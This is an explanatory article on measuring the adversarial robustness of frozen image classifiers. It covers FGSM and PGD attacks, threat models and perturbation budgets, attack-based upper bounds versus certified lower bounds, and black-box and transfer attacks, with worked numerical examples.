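# Attacking a trained classifier without retraining it: what the result says about vulnerability, and how it compares with adversarially trained defences

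## What it means to attack a classifier without retraining it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, and the good ones get nearly all ordinary test images right. They do much worse on images that somebody has altered to make them fail, even when the alteration is too slight for a person to notice. Attacking a classifier without retraining it means leaving the trained program unchanged and searching for such alterations. How often the search succeeds gives an estimate of how vulnerable the classifier is. Adversarial training, the best-known countermeasure, changes the classifier by training it on altered images, in the hope that fewer alterations will work on it afterwards.

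### Weights, loss and the input gradient

A neural network that classifies images gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. It receives the image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The scores depend on those numbers and on the network's weights, which are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts.

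Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does on that image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and rises to 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss over many labelled images. At each step, the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and then moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction. The same software can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to the image, without changing the weights. This input gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if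 that value increased. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* does this in a few lines of code. It loads a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, turns off further training, and computes the gradient with respect to a picture of a Labrador.

A frozen classifier is one whose weights do not change during the attack. A standard-trained model is trained only on ordinary data, with no attacked inputs.

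### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every image they tried. The paper shows a handful of randomly picked photographs that the network AlexNet had classified correctly, all of which it labelled as ostriches after they were changed.

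The same experiments show that adversarial changes can cause far more errors than random noise, even when the noise is larger. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. The damaging inputs therefore lie very close to ordinary ones, but they are rare enough that random sampling mostly misses them, so an attacker has to search for them.

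The idea began earlier, in security research. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, trace adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004. They also credit Szegedy's group and Biggio and colleagues with discovering independently, in the same year, that gradients make the search for adversarial examples efficient.

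### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within allowed limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limits are needed because an attacker without them could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. A threat model states these limits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that even researchers with no interest in security should specify a threat model, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

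In a common threat model for image classifiers, the attacker tries to make the classifier give any wrong label. In this white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can therefore compute input gradients. The attacker can change each test image by a small amount but cannot change the training data or the model. In security, these attacks are known as evasion. Evasion differs from data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, and from model theft, where the attacker queries a model to copy it or extract its details.

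A norm measures the size of a change to an image. The change, written $\delta$, is a list with one number per pixel value. Its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value in the list. Its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary distance in many dimensions. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest norm that the threat model permits.

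The most common budget is 8/255, about 0.031, in the L-infinity norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 before passing the image to the network. This budget therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 in either direction on the 0 to 255 scale. For example, a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 3 could end up with red from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0.

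An L2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes across the whole image. With the customary budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could change one colour value by about 127 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each. Changing every value by the full eight steps would give an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times that budget, so a value of epsilon can be interpreted only when the norm is stated.

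*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, uses both of these budgets for CIFAR-10 and a tighter one of 4/255 for ImageNet. Such values are chosen because no change within the budget should alter what the picture shows, so any change of label is the classifier's error. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting small norm-bounded changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Real attackers have no reason to respect a norm. Carlini and colleagues still defend the convention, because a classifier that fails against these limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models.

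### Raising the loss while the weights stay fixed

With the limits in place, the attack becomes a problem in optimisation. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all changes that respect the budget and leave a valid image. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The weights $\theta$ appear in the formula only as constants. The attack adjusts the image to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed images.

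The attacker wants a wrong label but works by raising the loss. The predicted label stays the same under tiny changes to the input and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The loss varies smoothly, so its gradient gives a direction to move in. It is a good but imperfect stand-in for the label. With cross-entropy and ten classes, a loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) means that the correct class holds more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. A loss above 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) means that the correct class holds less than a tenth, so another class must be ahead and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. Evaluators therefore use the loss to steer the attack and count wrong labels to score it.

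Szegedy and colleagues had instead required the wrong label and minimised the size of the change. These minimum-norm attacks need no preset budget. They test the same property of the frozen classifier, because an adversarial example exists within budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when the smallest change that produces the wrong label is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

The simplest attempt at the maximisation takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

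$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Near $x$ the loss is approximately linear, so changing a pixel value changes the loss by about its gradient entry times the size of the change. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel value separately, so under this approximation the best choice is to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The attacker computes one gradient, takes one step, and clips any value that has left the valid range.

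Goodfellow and colleagues also used this picture to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only $\varepsilon$. With 3,072 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.01 (an arbitrary figure) and $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, the shift is 0.96. Choosing the signs of the moves at random instead makes the contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the typical shift is then $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. That would account for how little effect random noise had in the 2013 experiments.

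For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM at $\varepsilon$ = 0.25 raised that rate to 99%. An $\varepsilon$ that large is acceptable on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits. Deep networks are only roughly linear, and the approximation gets worse with distance from $x$, so FGSM may well miss the worst allowed change against them.

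### Three accuracies

In a small experiment reported in *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a compact network on MNIST, saved its weights and attacked it with FGSM and PGD. PGD repeats smaller gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each one. The table gives the network's accuracy on the test images.

| L-infinity budget | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
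| 0 (no attack) | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

The top row is clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right. The rows below it are attacked accuracy, the share it still gets right after a particular attack. At a budget of 0.15, the two attacks give 60.20% and 32.47% for the same weights and images. Attacked accuracy therefore depends on both the classifier and the attack, and a reported figure is incomplete unless it names the attack.

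True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. It depends only on the classifier, the test inputs and the threat model, not on any particular attack, and it is the quantity an evaluator wants to know. For the network in the table, it is at most 32.47% at a budget of 0.15, because PGD produced errors on all the other images. (Images that the network gets wrong before any attack also count as errors, since changing nothing is an allowed change.) Computing the figure exactly is infeasible for most networks. Croce and colleagues note that under norm budgets the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no efficient method is known. In practice, people report attacked accuracy and try to make the attack strong.

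### Two kinds of model, one kind of measurement

It is tempting to set "attacking a finished model" against "adversarial training" as if they were rival methods for the same job. They do different jobs, and a formula from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, makes it easy to see how they relate:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

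$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack from the previous pages, run with the weights held fixed, and the outer minimum is training. Evaluating a frozen classifier involves only the inner step, while adversarial training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of images using the current weights and then adjusting the weights to do better on the attacked versions.

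Adversarial training produces a new classifier whose robustness is still unknown. The attacks during training ran on training images, against weights that have since changed, and usually with less computation than a careful evaluation would use. Measuring the new classifier's robustness requires freezing its weights and attacking it. It therefore makes sense to compare a standard-trained model with an adversarially trained one by freezing both and running the same attack on each.

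The model table that accompanies RobustBench has such a pair. Croce and colleagues list two networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, and score both on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The standard-trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an attacked accuracy of 0.00%. The adversarially trained network has 92.44% and 67.31%. (Adversarial training may not deserve credit for the whole gap, since the second network also learned from extra images that a generative model had produced.)

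Measurements like these are post-training evaluations, because the attack starts after training has ended. The term can be confusing, since in work on language models "post-training" is a stage of training. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) describes it as the stage that refines a model's general knowledge so that it follows instructions and matches human preferences, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists the usual techniques as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. All of these techniques change the weights, whereas a post-training evaluation leaves them fixed. Robustness research also uses the term in another way. The title of one RobustBench entry, *MeanSparse*, includes the phrase "post-training robustness enhancement", meaning a modification to a network that has already been trained. The modified network is a different classifier from the original and needs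 its own evaluation.

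## Why a successful attack is evidence and a failed one is not

A classifier is robust at a test image $x$ if it gives the correct label $y$ to every image the attacker could turn $x$ into. With $f_\theta(x)$ standing for the label that a classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts, the claim is

$$f_\theta(x + \delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \Delta.$$

One allowed change that produces a wrong label refutes the claim that a classifier is robust on an image. Anyone with the weights can verify the refutation without trusting the attacker's method, by checking that the altered image is within the budget and running the classifier on it once to see the label. Confirming the claim is much harder, since it means ruling out every allowed change. On a CIFAR-10 image with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so there are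 up to $17^{3072}$ allowed images, a number with 3,780 digits. AutoAttack makes several thousand passes through the network per image, so when it fails, almost all of the allowed images remain untried.

### An upper bound, and how loose it can be

The result on a whole test set has the same asymmetry. Every error that an attack produces is real, but the attack may have missed others, so

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy} \;\le\; \text{clean accuracy}.$$

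Clean accuracy is measured on unmodified images, and better attacks can only lower the accuracy measured under attack. An evaluator who runs several attacks on the same images can count an image as broken if any of them succeeds, and the resulting accuracy is still a valid upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

Croce and colleagues list 0.00% accuracy under attack for their standard-trained WideResNet. Accuracy can't be negative, so that figure is exact at that perturbation budget. The 67.31% they list for its adversarially trained counterpart is only an upper bound, because a better attack could still lower it.

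Ceilings can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, give results for a CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Under a version of PGD that raised the cross-entropy loss, the network's accuracy was still 89.48%. Under a version that raised a different loss, it was 0.00%. An evaluator who had run only the first attack would have called the network nearly immune, when in fact it fails on every test image. Nor was this a freak case. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. (One common cause is gradient masking, a condition in which gradients mislead an attack although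 adversarial examples exist.)

A failed attack can still be evidence that an image is robust, if the attack usually finds an adversarial example when one exists. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) measures how often an attack does so by modifying a defended classifier so that every test input is sure to have at least one adversarial example, then running the defence's original attack on it. For one published defence, the attack succeeded 4% of the time. If an evaluator starts with even odds on whether an image has an adversarial example, and an attack with that success rate fails, the probability that the image is robust rises only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.96), or 51%. After the attack was corrected, it succeeded every time, so a failure would then be much stronger evidence. It would still not be proof, because the success rate was measured on the modified classifier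 and might not carry over to the original.

### Distances, and a classifier small enough to solve by hand

The same reasoning applies to minimum-norm attacks. Any change such an attack returns causes an error, so the smallest change that causes one is at most that large. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write this as $d(x) \ge \lVert \delta^\star(x) \rVert$, where $d(x)$ is the distance an attack found and $\delta^\star(x)$ is the smallest change that causes an error. A robustness curve that uses the found distances to plot attacked accuracy against the budget can therefore lie above the true curve but never below it.

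For a linear classifier, both sides of this inequality are easy to compute. Take three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the score

$$s(x) = x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 0.7.$$

The classifier predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The input $(0.75, 0.5, 0.5)$ belongs to class A and has a score of 0.7, which is its margin. A change $\delta$ moves the score by $\delta_1 - 2\delta_2 + 0.5\delta_3$. If each entry of $\delta$ can be at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the attacker's best change is to lower $x_1$, raise $x_2$ and lower $x_3$, each by $\varepsilon$. The score then falls by $(1 + 2 + 0.5)\varepsilon = 3.5\varepsilon$. It reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2$, and any larger $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker flip the prediction.

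Suppose a weaker attacker alters only the first input. Lowering $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon$, so this attacker needs a change of 0.7 and overstates the true distance by a factor of 3.5. At a budget of 0.25, the attacker fails and records the input as robust. Yet the change $(-0.25, +0.25, -0.25)$ is within the same budget, takes the score to $-0.175$ and produces an error. A random change drawn uniformly from within that budget succeeds about 0.7% of the time, so a hundred independent draws would all fail nearly half the time, even with three inputs rather than 3,072.

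Running many attacks reduces the problem but can't remove it. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of minimum-norm attacks, take the smallest change that any of them finds for each image as the "attack frontier", and grade each attack by how close it comes to that frontier. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but the frontier is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would work. If every attack in the pool altered only the first input, they would all reach the frontier and all overestimate that change by the same factor of 3.5. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the grade is relative to the chosen pool. They also point out that a high score under AutoAttack may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the result alone doesn't show which.

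The calculation in the example covers every possible change, so 0.2 is the true minimum. No smaller change, in any direction, can lower the score by 0.7.

### Lower bounds from certification

Certification extends that kind of calculation to neural networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which somebody has a proof that no allowed change causes an error. It can't exceed true robust accuracy, so it gives a lower bound to set against the attack's upper bound:

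$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

Exact verification finds the true answer by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks consist of layers of linear sums followed by ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear and the problem is easy. But if $k$ units could be either on or off within the budget, there are up to $2^k$ cases. Researchers therefore usually settle for looser bounds that a computer can calculate in reasonable time (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*).

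The simplest of these methods is interval bound propagation. It starts from the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. If the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the final ranges, the method certifies the image. In the linear example with a budget of 0.1, the score must lie between 0.35 and 1.05, so it stays positive and no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

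Interval propagation takes little compute because it treats units as independent even when they aren't. For example, suppose two hidden units both copy the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The output is always exactly 0.1. But interval propagation allows the first unit to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6, so it computes a range from −0.1 to 0.3. Because that range includes both signs, the method can't certify the prediction, even though no allowed input could change it. A failed proof, like a failed attack, therefore doesn't show whether the classifier is vulnerable.

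Methods such as CROWN reduce this slack by carrying linear bounds from layer to layer, which preserves some of the dependence between units. They are slower, though. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ordinary CROWN takes about $Ln$ times as long as running a network with $L$ layers of $n$ units. The slower method is also not always better. They trained a small MNIST network to do well under interval propagation and then verified it in three ways at a budget of 0.3. Interval propagation certified 89.32% of the test images, CROWN 34.74%, and an older linear method 2.23%. All three are valid lower bounds for the same network, and the highest is the useful one. Interval propagation is normally the loosest of the three methods, but it did best here because training had adapted the weights to it.

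That dependence on training limits how useful certification is for a classifier that has already been trained. Zhang and colleagues note that interval bounds are very loose on a naturally trained network, so a certificate that takes little compute will often come out near zero for a standard-trained model, however robust the model is. Training for certification, meanwhile, lowers ordinary accuracy a lot on harder data. Google DeepMind's *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, a repository of code and trained networks, includes a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 33.30% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 47.14%. The adversarially trained WideResNet has no certificate, but its clean accuracy is nearly twice as high.

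Certification is also limited by network size. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018), Gowal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and certified 6.13% of them at a budget of 1/255. It was then the largest network whose certified accuracy beat that of a constant guess. Researchers now compare verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2026 competition in Lisbon, which again compared the tools on scalability and speed. For large image classifiers, attacks remain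 the usual way to get a robustness figure, and RobustBench ranks its models by the results of attacks.

Randomised smoothing avoids the size problem by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Zhang and colleagues note that smoothing can certify any model, though only in a probabilistic sense. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common label appears with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then no change with an L2 norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the smoothed label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, this radius is 0.58. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers L-infinity changes of only up to about 2.7/255, compared with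 the usual 8/255.

The evaluator also has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate takes many runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it gives no lower bound for the bare network if that is the system deployed.

### A bracket around one MNIST model

A good certificate and a good attack on the same network can together bound its true robust accuracy tightly. For an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the certified accuracy is 93.32% and the accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 percentage points apart.

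This works only if both figures describe the same weights and the same test images, which is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues report a best verified error of 7.02% at this budget, or 92.98% certified accuracy, but for a network with a clean accuracy of 98.18%. Croce and Hein attacked a network with a clean accuracy of 98.38% and a previously reported robust accuracy of 96.38%, and they cite 93.32% as its verified lower bound. The Google DeepMind repository lists the same three numbers for a single downloadable network, which is almost certainly the one Croce and Hein attacked.

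Croce and Hein used the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images. Google DeepMind's table doesn't name its test set, but it was probably the same one, because the two clean accuracies match to a hundredth of a percentage point. If so, the 10,000 images divide as follows.

| Status at a budget of 0.3 | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 162 |
| Right at first, wrong after AutoAttack | 442 |
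| Proved robust | 9,332 |
| Undecided | 64 |

Before AutoAttack, the best available upper bound was the 96.38% from Google DeepMind's own 20-step PGD attack, which left 306 images undecided. AutoAttack produced errors on 242 of them, although PGD had failed on all of them. Most of the improvement came from Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four components, which uses random search without gradients and reached 93.97% by itself. Given enough time, an exact verifier could settle all 64 remaining images, whereas a stronger attack could settle only those that are vulnerable.

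### Why the weights must stay fixed

An adversarial example shows that one particular set of weights makes an error. In the linear example, the change $(-0.25, +0.25, -0.25)$ causes an error. Suppose retraining changes the second weight from −2 to −1, and the score at the original input is still 0.7. The same change now lowers the score by only 0.625, to 0.075, and the prediction is right. The old example does not show that the new classifier is vulnerable, and an attacked accuracy computed from old examples is no longer an upper bound for it. An evaluator measuring the deployed classifier's attacked accuracy must therefore attack the deployed weights and keep them fixed throughout.

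Keeping the weights fixed does not always keep the classifier the same, because some layers behave differently in training and in use. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales values using the current batch of images during training and stored averages afterwards. An attack on a network left in training mode is therefore an attack on a different function, even though no weight has changed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* corrected a mistake of this kind and raised an attack's success rate from 4% to 100%, partly by freezing certain layers properly at inference and partly by increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75.

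A fixed function also makes the result reproducible, because the evaluator can save the altered images and a sceptic can rerun them without repeating the search. Defences that add randomness at prediction time weaken this. The same image may get the right label on one run and the wrong label on the next, so one wrong label is no longer decisive. For such defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each step of the attack and reported the mean accuracy over five runs. For one defence with a previously reported accuracy of 52.8%, they got 26.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.85. Such a figure bounds how often the classifier is right on average.

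### Scores that need no attack

Since attacks are expensive and their failures prove nothing, some researchers have looked for scores that do without them. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use a generative model to produce new labelled images and run the classifier once on each. If $p_c$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct class and $p_k$ its confidence in the strongest rival, the score for the image is

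$$g = \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\cdot \max(p_c - p_k,\; 0),$$

and the GREAT Score is the average over the generated images. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so Li and colleagues could apply it to online face-recognition services whose weights they didn't have. They also ranked 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench. The order agreed closely with AutoAttack's, for as little as one two-thousandth of the computation on CIFAR-10.

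Li and colleagues also make the stronger claim that $g$ is a certified radius, meaning that no change with a smaller L2 norm can alter the prediction, and that the average is a certified lower bound for the images the generator produces. The linear classifier is a counterexample. Its true L2 distance to an error is the margin divided by the L2 norm of the weights, $0.7/\sqrt{5.25} \approx 0.31$. Turning the score of 0.7 into probabilities with the usual logistic function gives 0.668 for class A and 0.332 for class B, so $g \approx 0.42$, which is larger than the distance at which the prediction flips.

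Multiplying the three weights and the constant by 10 widens the gap between $g$ and the true distance. No prediction changes, so the true distance is still 0.31, but the classifier becomes far more confident and $g$ rises to 1.25. For $g$ to be a valid radius, the confidence gap would have to shrink by no more than about 0.80 per unit of L2 distance. The score is computed only from outputs on the generated images, so it can't show whether this condition holds. Relying on the score means assuming that confidence falls gradually around each image, which is false where there are adversarial examples.

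A second assumption is that the generated images resemble real ones, since the score describes robustness only on generated images. Li and colleagues prove that about 32,000 generated images are enough to get within 0.1 of the full average with 95% probability. This bound covers only sampling error, so it would not reveal a generator that produces unusually easy images.

Other attack-free scores rely on different assumptions instead of a found adversarial example. CLEVER, an earlier method that Li and colleagues discuss, estimates the steepest rate at which the network's outputs can change near an image and converts it into a distance. Because the estimate is statistical, it can be too low, and Li and colleagues note that the resulting distance isn't a certified radius. The Robustness Difference Index (RDI) compares distances between the network's internal features within classes and across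 them. It assumes that small pixel changes can't easily move well-separated features, which needs checking for each network.

The agreement with AutoAttack's ranking is still useful to someone who has many similar models to screen and can attack only a few. Relying on it for a new defence would be risky, especially if the defence makes the network more confident. Li and colleagues offer a calibrated version of their score that addresses the scaling problem by adjusting the classifier's output layer to fit adversarial changes found by a minimum-norm attack.

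## Choosing the attacker, the budget and the test inputs

When Hummel and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with PGD, the same network classified 97.58% of the test images correctly at a budget of 0.02 and 0.41% at a budget of 0.30. Before running an attack, the evaluator chooses what the attacker can see, how large a change to allow, and which images to use. Attacked accuracy depends heavily on these choices, and a poor one can make even an excellent attack uninformative.

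### What the attacker can see

| Access | What the attacker gets | What the attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, and so the gradients | Whether damaging changes exist within the budget |
| Score-query | Class scores for each image submitted | Whether an outsider could find such changes in a given number of queries |
| Label-only | Only the predicted label for each image submitted | The same, for a system that hides its scores |
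| Transfer | Nothing from the target, but another model to practise on | Whether changes built on another model work without any queries |

White-box access is the usual choice for measuring vulnerability, because true robust accuracy depends on whether damaging changes exist, however hard they would be for an outsider to find. In their NIST taxonomy (2025), Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge of a system is a very strong assumption, but say the main reason to make it is to test the system against the worst-case attacker. A classifier that no white-box attacker could fool would also be safe from attackers who are allowed the same changes but have less information.

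Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. They allow the defender a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A network's weights are a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them means training another network.

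Black-box attacks do not use the target's internal details. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 of them and sorted them partly by whether the attacker can query the target and what the target returns. An online service may limit queries or charge for them, and an attacker may make fewer to avoid suspicion. But someone who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware can query it as often as they like.

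AutoAttack's Square Attack is a score-query attack. Croce and Hein gave it 5,000 queries per image against an adversarially trained ImageNet network at 4/255, and the network still classified 46.8% of 1,000 images correctly. Under the full AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 27.6%, so Square Attack missed adversarial examples that existed for 192 of the images. A company that offers its model through an online service might care more about the 46.8%, but that figure applies only to this attack and this number of queries.

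Showing how accuracy falls as the attacker does more work is more informative than reporting only the final accuracy. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against the number of attack iterations. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations resists that attack better than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. An evaluator can also plot accuracy against the number of queries.

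Label-only attacks suit systems such as a face-recognition tool that reports only "match" or "mismatch". They need many more queries than score-based ones, so a modest query limit can make a classifier look much stronger than it is. Croce and colleagues point to a public leaderboard based on RayS, one of the best label-only attacks of its time, where robust accuracies tended to be too high even compared with those in the defences' own papers. However, a defence is less likely to block label-only attacks by accident, since they need neither gradients nor scores.

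More information should never hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it, yet some published attacks that use more information do worse than attacks that use less. For example, some services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues built an attack for that setting that beat the previous ones, but it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. An evaluator should therefore run the strong attacks designed for less access as well as those designed for the access in the threat model.

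Transfer attacks apply when the attacker can't query the target, as when somebody writes malware to get past a filter on a victim's machine. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to compute changes to 1,000 images, then tested the changed images on other networks. The budget was large, at 16/255. Ten small FGSM steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, on only 7.5%. A single full-sized FGSM step fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% but the transformer on 11.9%. GRA, a method designed to transfer, fooled the transformer on 46.3%. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust, especially if the evaluator reused images from an ordinary white-box attack.

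Real attackers can combine these kinds of access. An attacker who has a model similar to the target can make an adversarial image on that model, then refine it by querying the target. Suya and colleagues improved an older query attack by giving it similar models, and a newer paper's claim to have beaten the older attack no longer held.

The evaluator also has to decide which errors count. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not the reverse. Counting any wrong label as a successful attack would then overstate the problem.

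### The floor effect

A budget can be too large to be informative. The standard-trained WideResNet listed by Croce and colleagues scores 0.00% at 8/255, and most standard-trained image classifiers score close to zero at the usual budgets. A score this low shows that a model is vulnerable, but not whether it is more or less vulnerable than another model with the same score.

An attack budget that is too large or too small can hide differences in robustness between networks. Suppose one network fails on every image once the attacker can change each colour value by 1/255, while another does so only at 4/255. At 8/255, both have an attacked accuracy of zero. With a tiny budget, every network scores close to its clean accuracy.

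*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) gives results for ImageNet networks at an L2 budget of 3.0, enough to change every colour value in the usual 224-by-224 image by about two steps on the 0 to 255 scale. PGD reduced accuracy from 73.36% to 0.35% for a standard-trained VGG16 and from 76.13% to 0.13% for a standard-trained ResNet-50, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 57.90% to 35.16%. The gap between the adversarially trained network and the other two is large enough to be meaningful, but the 0.22-point gap between the standard-trained networks is too small. Their order reverses on a smaller version of ImageNet with fewer classes, where accuracy under attack was 2.17% for VGG16 and 4.74% for ResNet-50. The paper also reports that running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 made only a marginal difference, but even that could easily change the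 order of 0.35% and 0.13%.

The simplest remedy is to test smaller budgets as well. Hummel and colleagues ran PGD on their MNIST network at six budgets. Accuracy was barely below the clean figure at 0.02, but fell to 75.14% at 0.10, 32.47% at 0.15 and 6.02% at 0.20. Nearly all the useful information about this network comes from budgets between 0.05 and 0.20, so an evaluator who tested only the usual MNIST budget of 0.30 would have missed it.

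For a standard-trained CIFAR-10 network, the useful range of budgets may lie at or below 1/255. An ordinary image file can't store a smaller change because its colour values are whole numbers. Budgets below 1/255 can still help to rank models, even if they don't describe a practical attack.

### Robustness curves and the median distance

Plotting attacked accuracy against the budget gives a robustness curve, which avoids having to guess the right budget in advance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* argues for such curves because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a classifier's overall behaviour.

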